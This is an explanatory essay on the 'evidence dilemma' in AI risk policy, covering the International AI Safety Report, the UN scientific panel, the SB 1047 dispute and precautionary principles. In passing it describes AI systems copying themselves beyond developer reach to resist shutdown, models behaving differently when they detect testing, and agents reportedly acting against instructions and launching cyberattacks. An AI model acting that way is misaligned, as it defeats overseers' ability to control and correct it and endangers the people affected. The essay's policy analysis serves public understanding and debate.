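# The evidence dilemma and standards of proof in official AI risk rankings

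## What the evidence dilemma is and who describes it

The evidence dilemma is the choice governments face when a risk from artificial intelligence is plausible and severe but unproven. If they act early on limited evidence, their rules may be ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late. The term comes from the International AI Safety Report, a series of scientific assessments that began with an agreement among governments in 2023. Other public bodies have since used the term.

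In 2025, several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released them with additional safeguards, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the second edition of the report. Suppose a minister must now decide whether to make such safeguards compulsory. The tests did not show that a novice would succeed, and it remains hard to judge how far the difficulty of getting and handling the materials stops people. Legislating would burden developers unnecessarily if those barriers would have held anyway, but if the minister waits and the barriers fail, the proof will come from an outbreak.

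Biological weapons are a case of misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm (the report's term is "malicious use"). A more ordinary case is a fraudster who clones a person's voice to extract money from a relative. Loss of control is a different kind of risk, which can arise without anyone intending harm. It covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its developer can't reach and keep working there after the developer tries to shut it down.

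The minister's evidence comes mostly from two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually before release. Testers might give it software with security holes and count how many it finds. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. An uplift study measures how much AI helps people with a task. For example, one group of novices plans a laboratory procedure using only internet search, another uses search and a chatbot, and experts grade both sets of plans. The difference between the grades is evidence about marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools allow.

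The evidentiary threshold is how strong the evidence for a risk must be before a body lists the risk, gives it priority or acts on it. The companies in 2025 set a low threshold, since being unable to rule out a danger was enough for them to apply safeguards. A ministry that legislated only after a confirmed AI-assisted attack would have set a very high one. Much of the argument about the evidence dilemma is about how high this threshold should be and whether it should be the same for every risk.

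### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government, thirty nations agreed there to build a shared understanding of the risks of the most capable AI through an independent international report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, became the report's chair. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a blog post on the project, he names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as its inspiration. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, but the AI report's writers have full discretion over its content.

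The project has produced three main texts. An interim report with 75 contributing experts came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025 with 96 experts, and the second in February 2026 with more than 100. All three cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots.

An Expert Advisory Panel gives the report its official standing. About 30 governments, the European Union, the United Nations and, since 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominate its members. The panel advises on the report but does not write it, and in 2026 it gave only technical feedback. The United States had a nominee on the 2024 and 2025 panels but is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition. Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the interim report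 to avoid conflicts of interest, but later let firms such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind review drafts of the full editions. Panel members can publish their disagreements, as Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe did in 2024 when he objected that the tone was excessively negative.

None of the three texts recommends a policy, which is why they describe the dilemma in detail without saying how to resolve it. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), left policymakers to judge how much "prudence and caution" an ambiguous risk deserves. Bengio, the chair, is free to recommend action elsewhere. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, of September 2026, he told the Council that AI agents from leading companies had recently acted against instructions and launched cyberattacks on their own, and his message was "We must act now".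 The chair's opinions are worth keeping separate from the report's findings, because critics and admirers both tend to merge them.

### How the wording changed

The 2024 interim report does not use the term "evidence dilemma" in its executive summary, introduction or glossary, but it contains some of the idea. Bengio and the other contributors warned that regulation struggles to keep pace with the market, so a regulatory fix may be outdated by the time it takes effect. In their conclusion they invoked the precautionary principle, a family of principles holding that lack of full proof is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. They drew modest consequences from it, namely an urgent need to broker consensus and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks.

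The full term appeared eight months later among the key findings of the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which attributed the dilemma to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress. The 2026 edition includes the term in its glossary, and its stated overall aim is to help policymakers deal with the dilemma.

In July 2026 a second institution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, adopted the term. The UN General Assembly had created the panel the year before, with a mandate to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity under two co-chairs, Bengio again and the journalist Maria Ressa. Their first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), uses the term for a noticeably different statement.

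| Text | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, January 2025 | Measures may turn out ineffective or unnecessary | Society may be unprepared, or mitigation may have become impossible |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures, or adopt harmful ones | Society may stay vulnerable to serious harm |
| United Nations, July 2026 | None given | Once the evidence exists, it may be too late to decide |

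The 2026 edition describes a more serious risk of acting early than the 2025 edition does. The 2025 edition warns of unnecessary rules, which waste effort but can be repealed, while the 2026 edition warns of harmful rules that become entrenched. A reader who weighs the 2026 version will be slower to legislate. The description of waiting also changed. In 2025 the alternative to early action was waiting for "stronger evidence"; in 2026 it is, in several places, waiting for "conclusive" evidence. A careful regulator might well wait for stronger evidence, but few people would defend waiting for conclusive evidence. The 2026 edition uses both phrases, sometimes within a few pages, so the difference may be loose drafting rather than a change in position.

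In the UN panel's version, policymakers need evidence to decide well, but by the time it exists the moment to act may have passed. This version leaves out the risk of acting too soon, except for what a reader might infer from the need for evidence. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* refers instead to the time when the evidence is "clear", which may be later than when it exists. Taken literally, this is closer to a deadline than to a dilemma, and it favours early action. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, drew that conclusion at the launch, with the message "do not wait" to governments, as reported in UN News' *‘The science is here’*.

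At least five of the UN panel's 40 members had already worked on the International AI Safety Report as chair, writers, advisers or national nominees: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. The panel's endorsement is therefore not independent confirmation, and it adds little to the case that the framing is right. It does show that the framing has spread to a body with a wider membership.

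The problem is older than the debate about AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but cannot foresee the reasons to do so. By the time those reasons are clear, the technology is so embedded that change is slow and expensive. The AI version is similar, but in the 2026 edition bad policy becomes entrenched rather than the technology, and the danger of delay is harm to an unprepared society more than the expense of changing course.

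### Why the evidence comes late

The evidence dilemma arose while the first edition was awaiting publication. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI shared results in which its new model, o3, beat every earlier system on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note saying there was not yet any information to confirm or rule out major new risks from o3.

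In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues explain the causes more fully, listing ten obstacles in four groups. Two groups, gaps in scientific understanding and information asymmetries (developers know things that outsiders do not), create the dilemma. The other two, market failures and problems of institutional design and coordination, make it worse because they persist even when evidence is available.

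The scientific gaps start with training. Developers optimise a model for a mathematical target, such as predicting the next word, that only partly captures what they want from it. They therefore cannot fully predict how it will behave, and researchers cannot reliably trace why a given input led to a given output. Tests before release do not fully make up for this, because their results do not reliably predict how a model behaves, or what harm it does, in the world. This problem is called the evaluation gap. In one study, language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently when they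 do.

Information asymmetry is a different kind of obstacle, because the knowledge exists but outsiders don't have it. Companies say little about their training data, partly to protect trade secrets and security. That data matters for risk because, as researchers have shown, filtering it can keep a model from learning about biological threats. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Companies also run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, so they hold the newest evidence about risk and have the most to lose from publishing it.

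Even if all of that were solved, a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a rival that does not. Much of the damage from AI also falls on third parties, such as people whose faces appear in fake intimate images. Courts might make companies pay for this damage, but a victim would have to trace the harm to a particular design choice and then to the firm that built the model, the one that built the application, or the one that deployed it. It is uncertain whether existing liability law can handle this.

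Institutions are also slow. Major laws take years, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 11 to 64 times longer during the two years a law might spend in drafting and negotiation. Some rules are already becoming outdated. Several governance schemes give developers extra duties based on how much computing power went into training, but developers have since learned to make models more capable by letting them compute for longer when they answer. Applications in health care, finance and education across the world rely on a small number of models, most of them from the United States and China. One fault can therefore affect many sectors at once, often in countries whose regulators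 have no authority over the developer.

The 2026 writers' rule keeps them from saying so, but each group of problems calls for a different response from governments. Governments can reduce the information asymmetry fairly directly by requiring disclosure, and China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures. They can fund research into the scientific gap but cannot close it by law. More evidence will not fix the market and coordination failures, so a government that treats the dilemma purely as a shortage of data may become well informed and still be unable to act.

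### Reading an order where no one publishes a ranking

An official risk ranking is the order of importance that a government or intergovernmental body gives to AI risks. The body may state this order or imply it by what it lists, tests and funds, and by which harms it calls established. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel's assessment explicitly ranks the risks, so any ranking has to be inferred. The International AI Safety Report groups risks by source, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and their order in the table of contents does not indicate importance.

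The 2025 edition counted biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms already "well established". The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as topics to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues explain that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest, and that other bodies cover the broader concerns. So strong evidence was not enough to keep a risk among the report's topics. The UN panel also limited its scope, to "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks.

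Section length is another rough clue to how much weight the report gives each risk. In the 2026 edition, loss of control has the longest risk section, at eight pages, compared with seven each for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks, and five for reliability. A long section may only mean that experts disagree and the writers had more to explain. Budgets and testing programmes can favour misuse instead, because a government can fund tests only for risks that someone knows how to test. That is the reason to suspect that demanding standards of proof raise misuse above loss of control in official priorities, regardless of what the scientific reports cover.

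Governments and their advisers have three main answers to the dilemma. The first is to demand strong evidence before imposing binding rules. The second is to act on weak evidence when the harm could be irreversible, as Bengio urged the Security Council to do. The third is to adopt policies that produce evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes this third approach. It quotes the dilemma from the first edition and supports public transparency, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events.

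## The case for strong evidence before binding rules

Most people who ask for strong evidence don't demand it before every AI law. In September 2024, seventeen researchers, most of them computer scientists at American universities, wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks involved should meet a high standard (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They reasoned that major legislation can do more harm than good when lawmakers don't clearly understand the risks they want to reduce.

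They wanted governments to be fairly active below that level, through transparency requirements, tests before release and reports of harm afterwards. They expected much riskier models in the near future. They also proposed a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific dangerous capability, to suitable responses. Two officials who disagree about how likely AI is to cause large cyberattacks might still agree on what to do if the attacks began.

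The weak point is the term "highly committal", which the seventeen did not define. One of them, Arvind Narayanan, later came close to a definition in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute written with Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton. They argue that a measure needs more justification if it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm. It needs even more if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if the executive bypasses normal lawmaking to impose it. By this standard, voluntary testing before release needs relatively little justification, while a licence for every new model would need a lot, because it would restrict companies over what other people might do with their products.

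### What counts as strong evidence

In July 2025 the same seventeen researchers and three new co-authors considered standards for credible evidence, which differ between fields. Health officials mostly rely on randomised trials and observational data, while economic officials also accept theoretical work such as macroeconomic forecasts. Medicine has a formal system for grading the quality of evidence, but AI policy has barely begun to build one. The group thought the International AI Safety Report was well placed to help build one. Its writers consider peer review, but also make their own judgement of a source's originality, impact and openness about methods.

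The group also acknowledged that experts have not settled what evidence would show that leading models make biological weapons easier to develop. This is a problem for a position that asks for a high standard, because ministers can't apply a standard that nobody has written down, and opponents of any rule can always say that the evidence falls short of it. The group proposed that governments help scientists reach a consensus and, in the meantime, adopt policies that generate evidence.

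In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found the four milestones at the end of the 2024 article easy to agree with but "unworkably vague". The first was a taxonomy of risks, but a public database that sorts AI risks into categories already existed when the article came out. Casper and colleagues worried that others could use such undemanding goals to look busy while they put off regulation. The proposals that followed in 2025 were much more specific, which answers a good part of this complaint.

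### Marginal risk against an internet search

Both versions of the argument use marginal risk as the test. Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers to apply this test to harms ranging from scams to biological attacks, using existing technologies such as internet search as the baseline.

A hypothetical uplift study shows how the test works. A hundred novices plan a dangerous laboratory procedure using internet search, and experts judge 20 of the plans workable. Another hundred novices use search and a chatbot, and experts judge 26 of their plans workable. About a quarter of the chatbot group succeeded, but that is only 6 percentage points more than with search alone. With groups this small, even that difference could easily be chance.

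The novices would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppose one in fifty people with a workable plan gets through these later steps. The chatbot then raises the overall success rate from 0.4% to 0.52%, and even a perfect rule on chatbots could remove only the extra 0.12 percentage points. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their orders and stopped half of the attempts, the rate would fall to 0.26%, wherever the plans came from. This is why people who reason from marginal risk tend to favour defences at the later steps, which also reduce dangers that existed before AI.

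The result depends heavily on the baseline. If testers compare each new model with the previous one, five successive models could each add 6 points without causing alarm, although together they would have added 30. Kapoor and Narayanan use a demanding baseline for cyberattacks. They point out that free automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that defenders learned to use those tools too. They accept that language models bring real improvements but doubt that these call for extraordinary measures. A hospital with no security staff might prefer to compare what an unskilled attacker could do to it last year with what one could do this year. Bommasani and colleagues suggested fixing the baseline at ordinary search, which at least prevents it from rising with each new model.

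Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took the same idea further. In the December 2024 essay *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, which Casper and colleagues quote, Casado argued that governments should leave the existing regulatory regime only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in light regulation. Bommasani and colleagues would let thin evidence hold back only highly committal rules, but Casado's wording covers any new rule, including a duty to disclose test results. Developers hold much of the information about marginal risk, so a government that waited to understand the risk before requiring disclosure could wait a very long time.

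### Industry ties

Casado's interest was public, but Casper and colleagues found interests that the 2024 article had not disclosed. Five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect: Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. One was vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded firms such as World Labs, Databricks and Together AI. The article listed only their academic posts. In October 2024 the group added a note saying that several authors had other affiliations, but it didn't say which. Casper and colleagues considered the lack of disclosure a breach of research ethics, because policymakers might have read the article differently if they had known about these ties.

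The charge of undisclosed ties is fair, but it matters less to the argument than it may seem. Such ties are a reason to check the reasoning more carefully, and the reasoning here is easy to check. The article also called for more transparency from developers, which a company lobbying for its own convenience would be unlikely to do. In 2025 the group disclosed its ties by name, including Li's position at World Labs, Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale, and Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta. It also warned that the tobacco industry and fossil fuel companies, among others, have used "evidence-based policy" to justify inaction, and it cited Casper and colleagues' paper. The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper both wrote for the International AI Safety Report, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions.

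### The dispute over California's SB 1047

The argument had its largest political effect in California in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the most expensive AI models. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

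Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected to the bill in an August letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Lofgren's only source for this was a paper on marginal risk by Kapoor and others. Lofgren also argued that developers' liability would depend on standardised tests that did not yet exist, and that the bill largely ignored harms already occurring, such as discrimination and misinformation.

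Wiener (2024) replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. Wiener wrote that the bill addressed tangible dangers, such as engineered pathogens and attacks on the power grid, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models. About 30 other AI bills were going through the legislature, and several of them addressed the present harms Lofgren had listed. Wiener also argued that legislators who insist on completely clear standards before they act will never legislate.

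Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California then urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that Google and the open-source organisation Mozilla also opposed it. In an article published on 24 September, Bommasani and colleagues cited the debate over SB 1047 as a sign that experts disagreed about the evidence. Newsom vetoed the bill five days later.

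The veto message supports Lofgren less clearly than its reputation suggests. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But the governor would not accept a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities, a study of where the technology is heading. Newsom also objected that the bill covered only large, costly models, when smaller specialised ones "may emerge" as equally or more dangerous. This objection also relies on a prediction, for which the message gives no evidence.

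Much of the dispute was about how much the bill would bind companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. On that reading, Bommasani and colleagues' own standard would have required only modest evidence. Someone who focused on the liability and the shutdown duty could reasonably ask for more. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted catastrophic risks. For them, the phrase implied taking no action on those risks until more was known.

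The veto meant that companies building a powerful technology now "face no binding restrictions" from US policymakers, Wiener said in a statement that Legal Dive quoted. Newsom did commission the missing analysis, and Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen, helped lead it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

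### Why forecasts of catastrophe may not count as evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base policy on forecasts of AI catastrophe. Supporters of early rules often cite these forecasts because nobody can point to past AI catastrophes. If experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% over a few decades, the risk would obviously deserve to be a top priority. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by appealing to past cases, a theory or a personal track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each of these fails for AI extinction risk.

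Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Extinction through AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The pseudonymous blogger titotal argues similarly in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that too few people have died because of AI to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that cause concern. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a perfect reference class.

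A good theory can make up for missing cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often a very large one will occur. There is no comparable theory for AI risk. Some researchers use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation a human-level system would need, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people would keep control of the system.

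Risk estimates therefore rest on judgement, and judgements vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong record on other questions) put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, despite spending months trying to persuade one another.

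Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that track records can't show whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. The other is therefore better, but the two differ only on the one event in a hundred whose true probability is below 1%. Even there the difference in their scores is tiny, and luck on all the other questions outweighs it. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster comes out ahead, each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers.

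This last step is too strong because it assumes that the forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and roughly a hundred thousand questions are enough under either rule. Large exaggerations are even easier to detect. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million would see none of them happen, a result that would have only about a 5% chance if the forecasts were right. The main difficulty is that skill on those 300 questions might not carry over to AI, which is the reference-class problem again. The argument therefore depends mostly on its first step.

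A commenter on the essay raised a more basic objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, let alone "likely to increase" the danger, as they also say. Their defence is that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, who must justify their numbers because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a respectable political principle, but forecasting theory does not establish it. Someone who thinks companies are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it will place the burden on the companies.

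In a milder reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argued that explicit probabilities make people accountable, because others can later check who was right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They welcome forecasts of benchmark scores or effects on employment, but object to basing policy on forecasts of extinction.

### What premature rules might cost

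One fear is that early rules will expand and become permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan write for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors can track, and that competitors match the leading models within months. A government determined to keep a capability scarce would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then paid access to capable models, and eventually every release. Governments would be tempted to treat the next powerful digital technology the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software.

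Courts and officials eventually lifted the encryption controls, so a bad rule of this kind can be undone, although that can take years. Some measures are also less likely than others to lead to stricter ones. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of strong intervention to say where they would stop, and Wiener had done so in 2024 by calling licensing and government approval before release "overly invasive".

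Rules can also concentrate the market. Lofgren expected that developers who faced liability for other people's misuse would stop publishing open models, which smaller companies depend on. Wiener replied that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and that the shutdown duty ended once a model was no longer under the developer's control. His reply addressed the shutdown duty better than the liability, which could still have discouraged large developers from publishing their models.

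Restrictions on a few big models can also have wide effects. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. Every legitimate user lost access, as did any criminals using the models.

Early binding rules can also direct effort to the wrong place. Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They want hospitals and schools to get help finding their own security flaws, and orders for synthetic DNA to be screened. These defences work wherever an attack comes from, whereas rules that rely on keeping AI scarce could fail after one breakthrough that made training cheap. The best objection is that resilience needs new laws, new money and cooperation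 among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at all of this and has taken little concrete action. They also accept that limits on access might help in the short run, so a country that holds off on restrictions would have neither defence if the resilience programme never arrived.

### The position in late 2026

It has become harder to accuse this camp of underestimating AI since November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think too few people take seriously both AI's potential and the obstacles between a capability and its effects. The title refers to the quarter of a chart where people who do both would appear. AI might speed up drug discovery,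 for example, but clinical trials would still take years.

They now also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and want to measure progress towards it as an early warning. Most existing tests use tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly. In their own first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

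If people and organisations are slow to change, governments have longer to gather evidence, so waiting is less risky. This is plausible for jobs and medicine but much less so for misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt a tool. For loss of control, the argument depends on whether the measurements give enough warning. In a 2026 post, Narayanan described people's remaining role in AI research as essential for staying in control and warned that full self-improvement could upset the balance. Narayanan considers full self-improvement a better target for regulation than computing power or levels of harm. By Kapoor and Narayanan's definition, a rule against it would be precautionary, since it would restrict an activity before anyone had shown that the activity causes harm.

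## The case for acting on weak evidence when harm could be irreversible

People who want governments to act early usually admit that the evidence is incomplete. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the future was "uncertain and debated" and asked for action anyway. The argument for acting early is that the possible loss is extreme, that it may be irreversible, and that proof may come only with the harm itself.

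The case for acting on weak evidence depends on the harm being irreversible and arriving with little warning. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, a regulator can watch the complaints come in, change the rules and order refunds. Some irreversible harms also build slowly enough for people to see them coming. But nobody can recall an escaped pathogen, or a powerful model once thousands of people have copied its files. If the first clear evidence of danger is an outbreak, a government that waits for clear evidence will act too late to prevent that outbreak.

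Bengio compares AI development to a car speeding into dense fog. Sensible drivers slow down in fog without proof of an obstacle, because by the time they see one they may be unable to stop. But slowing a car adds only a few minutes to the trip, and people disagree about what would be lost by slowing AI.

### What Bengio and Guterres want governments to do

Bengio wants countries to agree that nobody should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. They would also need a licence and liability insurance, and would have to report all security incidents. These requirements go well beyond SB 1047, which would not have made developers convince outside experts before training a model.

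Bengio models his licensing proposal on medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. A drug company, however, can run trials that regulators know how to interpret. Developers of the most capable AI systems have no equivalent, since tests before release don't reliably predict what happens afterwards. Bengio said in July, as UN News reported, that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. If nobody can supply the proof, requiring it amounts to a ban on the most capable systems, which is a serious drawback. Bengio may accept that, since he told the Council that the companies could slow down if they chose.

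Guterres has asked for speed more than for any particular rule. According to a United Nations transcript of the July briefing, the reason for his "do not wait" message is that governments and the public will lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules. Days later in Geneva, he described AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance* quotes him on the chance to set the terms: "The door is still open. It will not stay open long."

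Rules become harder to impose once companies and ministries depend on a technology, so there is reason to act early even if no catastrophe ever happens. The people exposed to the risks have not consented to them, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on developers even if there is plenty of time. Neither argument depends on a forecast of disaster, so someone who distrusts such forecasts could accept both.

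At a summit in Barbados in November, Guterres asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Most of these measures would be far less burdensome than Bengio's licences, and many people who demand strong evidence before strict rules already support testing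 and incident reports.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong versions, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a well-known example of each. The weak example is the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This removes an excuse for inaction without specifying any action. The strong example comes from the 1998 Wingspread conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists held that people should take precautions even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. Bengio's proposal resembles the Wingspread statement, while most of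 what Guterres asks for would be consistent with the Rio Declaration.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of the strong version of the precautionary principle, but he has also defended precaution against catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three grounds for taking precautions against worst-case scenarios. First, people sometimes give too little weight to a small chance of catastrophic loss. Second, politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution has immediate costs and its benefits come much later. The third ground is the distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can't.

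*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) applies the theory of financial options to irreversible harms. A house buyer might pay a small deposit to hold a property while a surveyor checks the roof. Similarly, regulators who don't know how large or likely a harm is can give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later. For example, they could require AI developers to keep a new model's files private for six months of testing. Developers could still publish the files afterward, but they could never withdraw them once published. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, applies Sunstein's principle on catastrophes to AI and concludes that this principle would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat.

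If nobody can assign probabilities, officials could use the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule can recommend against precaution, although people often equate the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but it might also be unnecessary or fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water in any case. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment, because the lake might die anyway, and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Maximin would count against an AI law that might fail for the same reason, since the worst outcome with the law is the catastrophe plus the burden of the law.

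Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option that, at worst, falls least short of the best choice. Treating the lake needlessly wastes 5, but leaving it alone when treatment would have worked loses 7, so this rule favours treatment. It fits the case for early AI regulation better, because it can favour a law that isn't certain to work. But both rules ignore how likely each outcome is, which is a serious weakness when one possible outcome is terrible but far-fetched.

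Precaution can also affect how much evidence counts as enough. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel describes an old argument that this is partly a value judgement, because it depends on which mistake would be worse. A doctor who suspects meningitis starts antibiotics before the laboratory confirms it, because giving them unnecessarily is much less harmful than letting a patient die. The doctor can do this without overestimating the chance of meningitis. Some supporters of precaution want to give alarming evidence extra weight, but critics reply that this would distort people's beliefs over time. It is safer to estimate the danger as accurately as possible and require less evidence before acting.

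### When acting now beats waiting

A simple model with invented numbers shows how low the threshold should be. Let p be the chance that a risk is real. If it is real and nobody acts, society loses L. A measure costs C and averts a share e of the loss, so it saves eL if the risk is real and nothing if it isn't. On average, acting now beats never acting if

p > C/(eL)

With C = 2 and eL = 200, in whatever unit one likes, the threshold is 1%.

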